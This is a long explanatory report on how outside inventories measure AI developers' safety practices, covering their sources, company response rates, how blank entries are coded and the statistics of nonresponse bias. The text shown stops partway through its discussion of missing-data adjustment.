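# Measuring AI developers' safety practices when companies choose whether to respond

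## What do inventories of AI safety practices record, and where does the information come from?

An inventory of AI safety practices is a published index or database in which outsiders, mostly university researchers and nonprofit organisations, record what AI developers do about safety. A developer is the company or group that builds and releases an AI model or product. The outsiders have no power to demand documents, so they rely on what developers publish and what developers choose to say when asked.

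Three inventories come with detailed accounts of their methods. The AI Agent Index, produced by academics at Cambridge, MIT, Harvard and other universities, covers AI products that act on a user's behalf. Its first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), describes the products of 2024, and its second, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026), describes those of 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine leading AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run.

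The Future of Life Institute lists other inventories: a ranking of companies' published safety frameworks by the nonprofit SaferAI, two websites that Zach Stein-Perlman runs, and an OECD summary of what companies reported to the G7. The accuracy of these inventories matters because lawmakers use them. According to Wan and colleagues, the first edition of their index contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act.

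### Agents and safety practices

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human involvement. An agent can open a hotel booking site, fill in the form and pay, while a plain chatbot would only suggest a hotel. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's machine. Comet, a web browser from the search company Perplexity, carries out tasks across other people's websites. The business-software firm HubSpot offers agents that can start work by themselves when a customer database record changes. Most such products combine a language model from one of a few large companies with software for planning, memory and tools.

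Safety practices here include sandboxing, pre-release testing and stop controls. Sandboxing means running the agent in a closed-off environment so that a mistake or a hijacking cannot spread to the rest of the computer or network. Claude Code has a mode that does this for files and network access. In pre-release testing, the developer or outsiders working with it try to make the system misbehave before customers get it. OpenAI published such tests for ChatGPT Agent in a system card, the industry's term for this kind of safety document. The tests covered, among other things, the agent's usefulness for cyberattacks and attempts to talk it out of its rules. A stop control lets a person halt the agent in the middle of a task. Claude Code users can do that at any moment, while some business platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

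Inventories of AI safety practices are mostly based on disclosures, meaning what developers say publicly about what they do. A developer may leave out some of its practices or claim ones it doesn't follow.

### From a practice to an entry

For an inventory to record correctly that a developer runs its agent in a sandbox, someone at the company must first describe the sandbox publicly. A researcher must then find that description, which may be in a help-centre article or a few seconds of a conference video, decide whether it meets the field's definition, and enter a code. If any of these steps fails, the cell is left empty, and it looks the same whichever step failed.

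An empty cell in an inventory can mean that nobody found the relevant page. Wan and colleagues had their own team search public sources for information about six companies on 100 indicators, the individual questions on which they score a company. They also ran an automated research agent on the same sources. The agent found relevant material that the team had overlooked on 8 to 17 indicators per company, 13 on average, even though the team had designed the indicators and spent weeks searching. The agent also missed material that the team had found on about 8 indicators per company, and experts had to weed out its false leads.

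Staufer and colleagues instructed the annotators of *The 2025 AI Agent Index* to record tests of the agent itself and leave out tests of the underlying model alone, unless the developer presented them in the context of the agent. The rule is reasonable, since much of what makes an agent dangerous comes from its tools, memory and permissions. But a developer that tests its model at length and then builds an agent on it can have an empty cell under "safety evaluations", and a reader who skips the definitions will think the developer did no testing.

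### The AI Agent Index: public documents and a request for corrections

All these inventories rely mainly on desk research, which means collecting evidence from public documents without the developer's help. For the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, researchers started from 95 candidate products and kept 30: 12 chat agents, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise agents, which automate work inside businesses. According to the index's *Further Details* page, a product had to act with little oversight, be publicly available and work off the shelf. It also had to be significant in some way, for instance by drawing 10,000 searches or by coming from a developer worth at least a billion dollars. The list on the index's website shows that the 30 agents come from 22 developers, including five from OpenAI and three from Google.

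Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, or 1,350 entries, on subjects from price and legal domicile to memory and web conduct. Each annotator completed the same fields for every agent, so that definitions were applied consistently. At least one colleague reviewed each entry, and reviewers and annotators disagreed on only 37. The annotators read documentation, company websites, published papers and policies, watched demonstration videos, and opened accounts to explore the products where they could. They did no experimental testing, so they did not check, for example, how an agent identifies itself to the websites it visits. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code. An entry on sandboxing therefore records what the developer has written about its sandbox and can't establish whether the sandbox works.

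Staufer and colleagues then sent correction requests, which ask a developer to point out errors in its draft entry. They emailed every company a link to the draft on 12 December 2025 and set a deadline of 11 January 2026, four weeks that included the year-end holidays. They promised to keep the correspondence confidential and explained how to read the codes. Fewer than a quarter of the companies replied in any form. A correction request leaves it to the developer to object, so a developer that is content with an empty cell doesn't have to do anything.

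The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 cells, about 17%. Gaps are much more common in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and impact, where 135 of the 240 cells for the 30 agents, or 56%, have no public information. If both totals count the same kind of blank, these eight fields contain about 60% of the index's gaps but only 18% of its cells.

| Safety field | What the annotators looked for | Result for the 30 agents |
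|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Measures against harmful actions | No documentation for 9 |
| Sandboxing and containment | An isolated environment for the agent | Documentation for 9 |
| Risks evaluated | The scope of the risk assessment | System cards on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse for 7 |
| Internal safety evaluations | The developer's own tests and their results | No results for 25 |
| Third-party testing | Outside testers and what they examined | No information for 23, documentation for 3 |
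| Benchmarks | Capability scores that the developer reports | Scores for 9 |
| Bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure | Programmes for outsiders who find flaws | Programmes for 18 |
| Known incidents | Safety incidents and reported vulnerabilities | Incidents or concerns for 8 |

Enterprise agents have the largest share of empty safety cells, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release of February 2026, gives slightly different figures (63%, 64% and 43%), which put browser agents highest. The five browser agents have only 40 safety cells in total, so one cell changes their figure by 2.5 percentage points, and the order of the top two groups is not very reliable. The gap between either group and the chat agents is more reliable. Claude Code is the only agent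 with information in all eight fields, while Moonshot AI's and Manus's agents each have information in only one.

The 56% also depends on which fields count as safety fields. Most people would call stop controls a safety measure, but the index lists them under "autonomy and control". The results there are better, with 20 of the 30 agents having a documented way to pause or stop them. The eight safety fields also include known incidents, where an empty cell may mean that none have occurred.

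The 2024 edition covered more systems in less detail, with 33 fields for each of 67 systems, 18 of which came from academic projects. Casper and colleagues found a public safety policy for 13 systems (19.4%), results of internal safety evaluations for 5 (7.5%) and results of external ones for 6 (9%). They found documentation on how to use the product for 70%. In both editions, information about capabilities was plentiful while information about safety was scarce. Differences between the editions can't be read as a trend, because the 2025 edition dropped the small systems and kept only nine fields unaltered. A higher percentage in 2025 may only reflect the inclusion of bigger companies.

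### What an empty cell means

The editions also code missing information differently, which affects every count taken from them. In 2024, when the researchers found no information, they wrote "None" or "Unknown". A reader who sees "None" under safety evaluations cannot tell whether the developer runs no evaluations or the researchers found no information about them.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* distinguishes missing information from confirmed absence. It uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information, and "None" when there is evidence that the developer does not follow the practice. "Not applicable" marks a field that makes no sense for the product.

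Sandboxing shows why the difference between "None found" and "None" matters. Nine of the 30 agents have documented sandboxing. If the other 21 cells are all coded "None found", the number of agents that run in a sandbox could be anywhere from 9 to 30, because any of the other 21 might have a sandbox that its developer never wrote about. If five of the 21 are coded "None" instead, the range shrinks to between 9 and 25. A report could say that 70% of agents lack a sandbox only if all 21 were coded "None". The statement "Nine agents have documented sandboxing" is true in all three cases because it describes only what developers have disclosed.

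Counting an agent as "not applicable" also matters, because it removes the agent from the denominator. Of the 30 agents, 20 have documented stop controls, and the paper names four that lack them although they run autonomously. The other six are in neither group. The instructions to annotators describe the field as relevant for agents that run continuously or start on a trigger, so the question may hardly apply to some of the six. If all six are excluded for that reason, 20 of the remaining 24 agents (83%) have a documented stop control, compared with 67% of all 30.

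When the source is public documents, a researcher can record "None" only if a developer openly says it does not do something. Few companies have a reason to publish that, so nearly all the blanks are probably "None found". Readers tend to overlook this. The University of Cambridge press release describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which assumes that the evidence exists. A "None found" entry doesn't support that assumption, or a sceptic's assumption that the practices don't exist.

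### Asking the companies directly

A questionnaire can gather more than a correction request because it can cover matters on which no public document exists. The Future of Life Institute does desk research on 37 indicators in six areas, then uses a survey to fill gaps. For the summer 2026 edition, it emailed the survey to nine companies on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The report's main text gives the number of questions as 35, but the questionnaire has 34. Sixteen concern whistleblowing, meaning the channels and protections for employees who report wrongdoing or danger. The rest cover outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams and frameworks.

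Most questions are multiple choice. One asks whether the people who handle whistleblower reports need management's approval before they investigate. The institute tells companies in the instructions that they may skip any question that would be difficult or inconvenient, and that it will publish all answers in full. Seven experts then read the evidence and grade each company in each area they review, and companies know when they fill in the form that they will be graded.

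The survey lets the institute ask developers directly instead of searching for information, but it adds no check on whether companies do what they report. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that because companies control what they disclose, poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety work.

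The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks each company to write a report about itself. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies in 2025, and seven agreed to prepare a report addressing all 100 indicators. These companies had four weeks and could request up to two more. The researchers wrote reports for six other companies from public sources. Two team members scored every indicator separately, and then all 13 companies could dispute the results. At that stage, companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by almost 10 points out of 100.

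An earlier change of method had a larger effect. In 2023 the team gathered all the information itself, and the average score was 37. In 2024 it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies for reports, and the average was 58. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to information that companies had never published before, which covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Some of it was simple, such as a statement that the company used no human labour to create training data. The set of companies also changed, so the 21-point rise can't be attributed to the method alone. But every company that appeared in both editions published something new, so some of the information missing in 2023 was information that companies were willing to give when asked for it in a set format.

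The transparency index handles missing information more easily than the other inventories because it measures disclosure. If a company has not disclosed how much energy it used to train a model, for example, zero is the correct score, and scorers don't need to infer anything about hidden practices. Scorers who grade safety itself have to make that inference or explain why they don't.

### When developers do not answer, or answer to their advantage

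All three ways of involving the developer depend on its cooperation, which can fail in several ways. Unit nonresponse means the developer does not reply at all to the email about its draft entry or to the survey. Item nonresponse means it replies but leaves particular questions blank, as the Future of Life Institute's instructions explicitly permit. Selective answering means choosing which questions to answer, or answering a narrower question than the one asked, in a way that favours the developer. For example, a company asked about tests of its agent might describe tests of its model. Strategic self-reporting means tailoring or inflating answers because of how people will grade or read them.

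Readers of an inventory can see when a company hasn't answered, but a selective or inflated answer looks just like an honest one. In the first edition of the AI Agent Index, Casper and colleagues warned that developers could "game" such an index with perfunctory, selective disclosures. Partly for that reason, they chose not to turn their data into scorecards.

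## Which developers respond, and how do they differ from those that do not?

Response rates in the three inventories range from 23% to 74%, depending on the inventory and the year. Two of the inventories also score companies. In their recent editions, companies that responded scored much higher than those that didn't, but in the first two editions of the AI Safety Index, respondents scored lower.

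### The response record

Casper and colleagues drafted entries for all 67 systems in the 2024 AI Agent Index, then wrote to the developers, and 36% replied. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covered 30 agents and reported a response rate of 23%. Developers commented substantively on only four of them. The 23% could mean seven of the 30 agents or five of the 22 developers, since both round to the same figure. OpenAI makes five of the agents, so a single email from it might count once or five times.

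The Future of Life Institute sent companies a questionnaire with 85 questions for its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Only xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, answered it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed the institute to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. The institute then cut the questionnaire to 34 questions. Three of seven companies answered for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), five of eight for the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and five of nine for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

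The share of contacted companies that sent reports to the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 74% (14 companies) in 2024 to 30% (seven) in 2025, according to the project's page at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (2025).

| Inventory and edition | Asked | Answered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index, 2024 | Developers of 67 systems | About 24, counted by system | 36% |
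| AI Agent Index, 2025 | 22 developers of 30 agents | 5 developers or 7 agents; substantive comments on 4 agents | 23% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2024 | 6 companies | 2 | 33% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | 7 companies | 3 | 43% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 companies | 5 | 63% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 9 companies | 5 | 56% |
| Transparency Index, 2024 | About 19 companies | 14 | 74% |
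| Transparency Index, 2025 | 23 companies | 7 | 30% |

In 2025, the Transparency Index scored 13 of the 23 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI). The remaining ten have no score because they didn't agree to prepare a report and the team didn't compile one for them. The project's page lists only the 13. Wan and colleagues write that the majority of companies submitted reports, which is true of the 13 scored companies (54%) but not of all 23 (30%).

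Some of the ten companies may have had little left to report on. Five of the 14 companies that reported in 2024 have no score for 2025, including Aleph Alpha, which Wan and colleagues say has dramatically changed its business model. Others may have ignored the request. The list of scores doesn't show how many of the ten fall into each group, so readers can't use it to work out how many AI companies cooperate.

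All seven companies that sent reports in 2025 had also done so in 2024. They are among the nine companies with scores for both years, all of which reported in 2024. None of the other 14 companies that the team contacted in 2025 sent a report. Half of the 14 companies that reported in 2024 therefore did not report in 2025: Anthropic, Mistral and the five without a 2025 score. The longer list of companies contacted in 2025 explains little of the fall in the response rate from 74% to 30%, since seven reports from about 19 companies, as in 2024, would still be only 37%.

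The AI Safety Index's response rate fell from 63% to 56% between December 2025 and July 2026 because the institute added Mistral, which didn't answer. The number of respondents stayed at five. Among the six companies that have been in the index since the beginning, the number of respondents rose from two to three to five, then stayed at five. Each of the six has answered at least once. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which were added later, never have.

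### Did agent developers become less willing to answer?

The response rate in the AI Agent Index fell from 36% to 23%, but this may not mean that developers have become more reluctant to respond. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* explains in a footnote that the 2024 edition included academic research groups, which had a high response rate. The footnote doesn't give that rate, but it is possible to calculate how high it would have to be to explain the whole fall.

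Of the 67 systems in 2024, 18 were academic projects and 49 came from companies. A 36% response rate means about 24 replies, if each system counts once. If *a* of those replies came from academics, the company response rate was about (24 − *a*)/49.

| Academic replies, out of 18 | Academic rate | Company replies, out of 49 | Company rate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 15 | 31% |
| 11 | 61% | 13 | 27% |
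| 13 | 72% | 11 | 22% |
| 15 | 83% | 9 | 18% |

If about 70% of the academics responded in 2024, the response rate among companies that year was about 23%, the same as a year later. Dropping the academics could therefore explain the whole fall in the overall response rate. If more than 13 of the 18 academics responded, the rate among companies rose slightly.

An academic response rate of 70% is plausible. Casper and colleagues report that 33 of the 67 systems had released their code, including 16 of the 18 academic projects. That leaves 17 of the 49 company systems, or 35%. Researchers who have put their code online have little reason to ignore an email asking whether a description of their system is correct. Even if only half of the academics replied, the company response rate would have fallen from 31% to 23%, a difference of about two agents out of 30.

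The two editions also cover different sets of companies. The 2025 edition favours products from large or highly valued companies, which may be harder to reach than small start-ups. In 2024 the researchers sent out their drafts on a rolling basis over several months, while in 2025 all companies had the same four weeks around the end-of-year holidays. The changes in selection and timing could both have lowered the response rate without any company becoming more secretive.

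There isn't good evidence on whether agent developers became less willing to answer. The researchers could largely settle the matter by publishing how many of the 2024 replies came from academics and how the companies in both editions responded each year. Publishing this wouldn't break their promise of confidentiality to any company.

### Respondents and nonrespondents in the AI Safety Index

The AI Agent Index gives no scores and keeps its correspondence confidential, so outsiders cannot compare developers that replied with those that did not. The Future of Life Institute publishes its scores, which run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), and the names of respondents. A tick in the table means the company answered the questionnaire.

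| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 ✓ | 2.66 ✓ |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 ✓ | 2.31 ✓ | 2.28 ✓ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 ✓ | 2.01 ✓ |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 ✓ |
| Z.ai | 1.11 ✓ | 0.62 ✓ | 1.12 ✓ | 0.88 ✓ |
| xAI | 0.75 ✓ | 1.23 ✓ | 1.17 ✓ | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
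| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Mean of respondents | 0.93 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Mean of nonrespondents | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

In December 2025 and July 2026, every company that responded scored higher than every company that didn't. If responding had nothing to do with scores, a split this clean would occur by chance once in 126 times with five respondents among nine companies. But the split depends on tiny margins. In July 2026 the lowest-scoring respondent, Z.ai, beat the highest-scoring nonrespondent, Alibaba Cloud, by 0.01, and in December 2025 it beat Meta by 0.02.

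The difference in means is much larger, at 0.84 in December 2025 and 1.25 in July 2026. In July 2025, however, nonrespondents scored slightly higher on average. They included Anthropic, the top-scoring company, so a lack of response did not always indicate weak safety practices.

The main change between July and December 2025 was that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two high-scoring companies, began to respond. If they had not responded in December but had received the same grades, respondents would have averaged 1.53 and nonrespondents 1.57, leaving almost no gap between the groups.

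### What happened to companies that switched

Comparing a company with itself before and after it switched gets around some of this. Four companies have started answering and one has stopped.

| Interval | Companies that switched | Change in score | Mean change of the others (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to July 2025 | OpenAI started | +0.78 | +0.22 (−0.49 to +0.51) |
| July to December 2025 | Anthropic started | +0.03 | +0.27 (−0.06 to +0.65) |
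| July to December 2025 | Google DeepMind started | +0.32 | +0.27 (−0.06 to +0.65) |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | Meta started | +0.22 | −0.17 (−0.55 to −0.01) |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | xAI stopped | −0.52 | −0.17 (−0.55 to −0.01) |

Companies that started answering did not consistently gain more than companies that didn't switch. The scores of all four that started answering rose, and the score of the one that stopped fell. OpenAI and Meta rose by more than any company that didn't switch, but Anthropic's gain was smaller than the average for those companies, and Google DeepMind's was close to it. DeepSeek, which answered in neither July nor December 2025, rose by 0.65, the most of any company in that interval.

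xAI's drop in score is even less informative. DeepSeek gave no answers throughout, and its score fell by 0.55 over the same months, slightly more than xAI's. Both companies went from a D to an F in governance and accountability, which includes whistleblowing, the topic with the most questions in the questionnaire. Z.ai also went from a D to an F in that area even though it had answered, so missing answers may not be the reason for xAI's F.

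Nobody can separate the effect of the questionnaire from other changes made before the July 2026 edition, because only one company stopped answering it and one started in that interval. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's experts credited the company with more internal and external testing. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and on military use of AI, and two of the eight experts on its grading panel left while one joined.

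### Why respondents might score higher

Companies with better safety practices are not always more willing to describe them. Z.ai is the only company to have answered all four questionnaires, and its overall grade has never been better than a D. xAI answered the first three and never got above a D either. In the first edition, the two companies that answered the 85 questions scored lower on average than the four that didn't.

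Developers that answer also give the experts more evidence. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by July 2026, but the experts also had some details of Meta's and Google DeepMind's arrangements, partly through the questionnaire. In the first edition, Zhipu said in its answers that it watermarked AI-generated content, which it didn't seem to document on its website. Without the questionnaire, the experts would probably have graded Zhipu as though it had no watermarks.

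More evidence doesn't always raise a grade, though. When Anthropic first answered, in December 2025, its governance grade fell from an A− to a B−, while Google DeepMind's rose from a D to a C−. A detailed answer about whistleblowing can reveal to the experts that a company has no rules for investigating complaints.

If the extra evidence from the questionnaire produces the gap between respondents and other developers, the gap should nearly vanish in the grades for current harms. None of the questionnaire's four parts is about current harms, which the experts grade largely from benchmark results, product features and, since 2026, documented incidents. The gap was small in December 2025, when these grades, converted from letters to numbers, averaged about 1.4 for respondents and 1.3 for the others. In July 2026 it was much larger, with averages of about 1.8 and 0.6.

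That reversal came from changes in which companies were in each group. xAI got an F for current harms in both editions, but moved from the respondents to the nonrespondents. Mistral joined the index with another F and didn't respond. Moving xAI back to the respondents and leaving Mistral out shrinks the July gap from about 1.2 to about 0.3. These figures are rough because a letter grade covers a range of scores, but they show how much one company's decision can change a comparison between groups of four and five.

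The scoring method also contributes to the gap, because the Future of Life Institute counts answering the questionnaire as a safety practice. In the first edition, it lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if the company chose not to engage. Since then, engagement with the survey has been a separate indicator. For July 2025, the institute lists "None" for four companies and links to the answers of the other three.

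Companies get little credit for engagement, which is now one of ten indicators in one of six areas. The experts choose their own weights, but if they weighted everything equally, the difference between the best and worst mark on this indicator would change a company's overall score by about 0.07, roughly the same as the old deduction. That is too small to explain a gap of 1.25, but it could easily explain Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud. The finding that every respondent outranked every nonrespondent may therefore be partly a product of the scoring rules.

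Finally, corporate norms may make some companies both score low and not respond. In the July 2026 edition, four of the five American and British companies answered, but Z.ai was the only one of the four Chinese and French companies to do so. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in 2025 that its method was rather Western-centric and could lower Chinese companies' scores, because it rewards self-governance and public information-sharing, which matter less in Chinese corporate culture. The same norms could make a Chinese company less likely to fill in an American nonprofit's questionnaire. In later editions the institute gave its experts background on Chinese regulation to reduce the effect on scores, but that doesn't change a company's reasons for answering.

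### The same comparison in the Transparency Index

The 2025 Transparency Index also shows a large gap. Based on the published scores and group averages, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points out of 100, and the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged about 25. The groups overlap here, since Anthropic didn't write a report but scored higher than four companies that did (Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI).

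Three companies account for much of the 29-point difference in average score between companies that wrote their own reports and those that did not. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, and Writer and AI21 Labs also scored far higher than the rest. Without these three, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 36, which is 11 points more than those that did not.

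All three mainly sell to other businesses. The researchers put only one other company in the index, Amazon, in this category, and it also wrote a report. So all four business-focused companies took part, compared with three of the nine others. Stanford CRFM notes that business-focused companies are considerably more transparent than the rest. If corporate customers ask for this kind of documentation anyway, that demand may explain both the high scores and the willingness to write a report.

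Writing a report also raises a company's score directly, because the index awards points for disclosing information, which is what a report does. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put into the process. The 2024 reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If reports added as many points in 2025, they would account for more than half of the 29-point gap. The true figure could be lower, because some of what companies revealed in 2024 was still public in 2025 and the indicators were stricter that year.

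Of the nine companies with scores for both 2024 and 2025, only two stopped writing reports, and their scores moved very differently:

| | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Stopped writing reports | Anthropic −5, Mistral −37 |
| Continued, and scored lower | Amazon −2, Google −6, AI21 Labs less than −10, OpenAI −14, Meta −29 |
| Continued, and scored higher | IBM, Writer |

Mistral's loss was the largest of all nine, and Anthropic's was one of the smallest. Anthropic publishes a lot about its models without being asked, so the researchers could probably find most of what a report would have contained. Meta wrote a report but lost about half of its points, which shows that a company can cooperate with the people who compile an index and still become more secretive. Stanford University (2025) links Meta's decline to its publishing no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model.

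### Why companies don't answer

AI companies' response rates are not unusually low for business surveys. *Survey Response Rate Levels and Trends in Organizational Research* (Baruch and Holtom, 2008) found an average response rate of about 36% in published studies that surveyed organisations and about 53% in those that surveyed individuals. *What (Not) to Expect When Surveying Executives* (Cycyota and Harrison, 2006) found rates of around 30% for senior managers, and that the usual ways of encouraging people to respond did little for this group. Some of the rates for AI developers are above these averages and some are below. However, business surveys usually promise anonymity, while the Future of Life Institute publishes the answers under the company's name and grades them.

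Whether a company responds also depends on the request, not just the company. Seven companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index of December 2025. OpenAI and Google took part in both, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in neither. Anthropic and xAI answered the safety questionnaire but wrote no transparency report, and Meta did the reverse.

Tomaskovic-Devey, Leiter and Thompson argue in *Organizational Survey Nonresponse* (1994) that whether an organisation responds to a survey depends on its authority, capacity and motive to do so. Authority means that the person who receives the questionnaire is allowed to speak for the organisation. Capacity means that this person can get the information, and motive means that the organisation has a reason to share it.

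Who has the authority to answer probably explains much of the difference between academics and companies in the AI Agent Index. An email to an academic group reaches the people who built the system, and they can correct the entry themselves. In a large company, the engineer who knows how the sandbox works may need approval from lawyers and the press office before telling an outsider anything. In 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent links to material they had already published, which avoids this problem. The need for approval would also help explain why companies treat the two questionnaires differently. The Transparency Index has many indicators on training data, and Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit. Lawyers at such a company have good reason to be more careful about a report on its data sources than about a multiple-choice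 question on whistleblowing.

Capacity matters most for long questionnaires. More companies answered the Future of Life Institute after it cut its questions from 85 to 34, although the index was also becoming better known. Experience also seems to help. Wan and colleagues say that companies developed internal processes to prepare their reports for the 2024 edition, and every company that reported in 2025 had prepared a report before. But a shortage of staff doesn't explain well why Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, hasn't responded, when the much smaller Z.ai has answered every time. Giving companies more time doesn't seem to increase responses either. They had 18 days in autumn 2025 and up to six weeks in spring 2026, and five companies answered each time.

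The remaining factor is motive, which varies the most between companies. A company that has published little can gain from answering, because the experts would otherwise have almost nothing to grade. This fits the first edition, in which xAI and Zhipu answered. Anthropic already had the best score and extensive public documents, so it had less to gain. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. They scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all five ranked in the middle.

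Some companies may also reject the test itself. After coming last in July 2026, Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral lets customers download and adapt its models, and argues that they can build in the safety controls they need. A company with that view could expect questions about its own internal controls to make it look bad, whatever it answered. The objection is self-serving but has some substance, because a questionnaire about a developer's practices can't record the safeguards its customers add. It doesn't fully explain Mistral's silence, though, because Meta also released open models and wrote a transparency report in the year that Mistral stopped.

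The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and pointed out that more than half of them had taken part. Tegmark has an obvious interest in saying so, but the six companies the institute has graded from the start did become more willing to answer, as one would expect if public grades give companies a motive to respond. If that is the reason, companies also have a motive to give whatever answers will raise their grades.

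## How does silence distort the results, and how should it be scored?

Inventories usually report percentages, such as "86% of developers use a sandbox." If the figure comes from a questionnaire, it describes only the developers that answered, but readers take it as a statement about developers in general. Those that didn't answer may behave differently, and survey researchers call the resulting gap between the estimate and the truth nonresponse bias.

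### The size of the error

Suppose researchers ask *N* developers about a practice and *M* of them don't answer. Let *R* be the share of respondents that have the practice, and *S* the share of silent developers that have it. The true share among all developers, *T*, is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

*T* = (1 − *M*/*N*) × *R* + (*M*/*N*) × *S*

Subtracting *T* from *R* gives the error in a figure based on respondents alone:

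*R* − *T* = (*M*/*N*) × (*R* − *S*)

The bias is therefore the share of developers that didn't answer, multiplied by the difference between those that did and those that didn't. It is zero if everyone answers or if the two groups are alike, even when few answer.

In a hypothetical survey, researchers ask 30 developers whether they run their agents in a sandbox. Seven answer, a response rate of 23%, the same as in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Six of the seven have a sandbox. Eight of the 23 silent developers also have one, but the researchers don't know that.

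| Method | Calculation | Developers with a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | (6 + 8)/30 | 47% |
| Respondents alone | 6/7 | 86% |
| Silence counted as absence | 6/30 | 20% |

By the formula, the error in the respondents' figure is 23/30 × (86% − 35%), or 39 percentage points. Filling each blank with the respondents' average leaves the figure at 86%, so the error remains.

Counting silence as absence gives a figure that is 27 points too low. If the answers are honest, this method can only underestimate, because its only mistake is to count silent developers that have a sandbox as having none. It comes closer to the truth here than the respondents' figure does, but only because of the numbers chosen. If ten of the silent developers had a sandbox instead of eight, the respondents' figure would be slightly closer. In general, counting silence as absence gives the smaller error when silent developers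 have the practice less than half as often as respondents do. The researchers can't check this without the answers they didn't get.

### The chance that a developer answers

That calculation treats respondents and nonrespondents as two fixed groups. In reality companies switch, as five did over the four editions of the AI Safety Index. A more realistic version gives each developer *i* a response propensity *p*ᵢ, the probability that it answers when asked. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the developer has the practice and 0 if it doesn't. Over many repetitions of the survey, the respondents' average would be close to

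Σ*p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*p*ᵢ

because developers that answer often count more. Dividing the top and bottom by *N* turns the top into the average of *p* × *y* and the bottom into the average propensity. By the definition of covariance, the average of *p* × *y* equals the covariance of *p* and *y* plus the product of their averages. Subtracting the true average of *y* leaves

bias ≈ Cov(*p*, *y*) / average *p*

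The covariance is positive when developers with the practice are more likely to answer than those without it, and negative when they are less likely. In the invented case, six of the 14 developers with a sandbox answered (43%), compared with one of the 16 without (6%). If we use those rates as the propensities, the covariance is 0.091 and the average propensity is 0.233. Dividing the covariance by the average propensity gives 0.39, the same 39 points as before.

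The bias from silence depends on the question. Suppose the same seven developers also say whether they pay outsiders to report security flaws. Three of them do, and so do 11 of the 23 that didn't respond. The respondents' figure is 43% and the true figure for all 30 is 47%, so the error is under four points, although the response rate is still 23%.

The formula also has no term for motive. A developer may stay silent to hide a weakness, or because it has nobody to fill in forms. If understaffed developers also tend to lack sandboxes, the bias is just as large as if they were all hiding something.

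With so few respondents, chance also affects the result. Even if developers' propensity to respond were unrelated to sandboxes, the share among seven picked at random from these 30 would typically be off by about 17 percentage points. But the error would be equally likely in either direction, and a result as high as six out of seven would occur only about once in 40 tries.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

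Whether a researcher can correct the bias depends on why some developers don't answer. Answers are missing at random if, among developers with the same known characteristics, those with the practice are as likely to answer as those without it. The term is a bit misleading, since there can still be a strong pattern in who answers, such as large developers answering far more often than small ones. If size explains the whole pattern, the researcher can estimate the share with the practice separately for large and small developers and combine the two.

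Answers are missing not at random if, among companies of the same size, in the same country and in the same business, those without a sandbox answer less often than those with one.

Suppose that ten of the 30 developers in the invented case are large. Five of the seven answers come from large developers, all of which have a sandbox, and two come from small developers, one of which has a sandbox. A researcher who assumes that the developers that answered are typical of their size group would estimate that all ten large developers and half of the 20 small ones have a sandbox, or 67% overall. The true figure is 47%, and the unadjusted share among those that answered is 86%, so adjusting for size removes only about half of the error.

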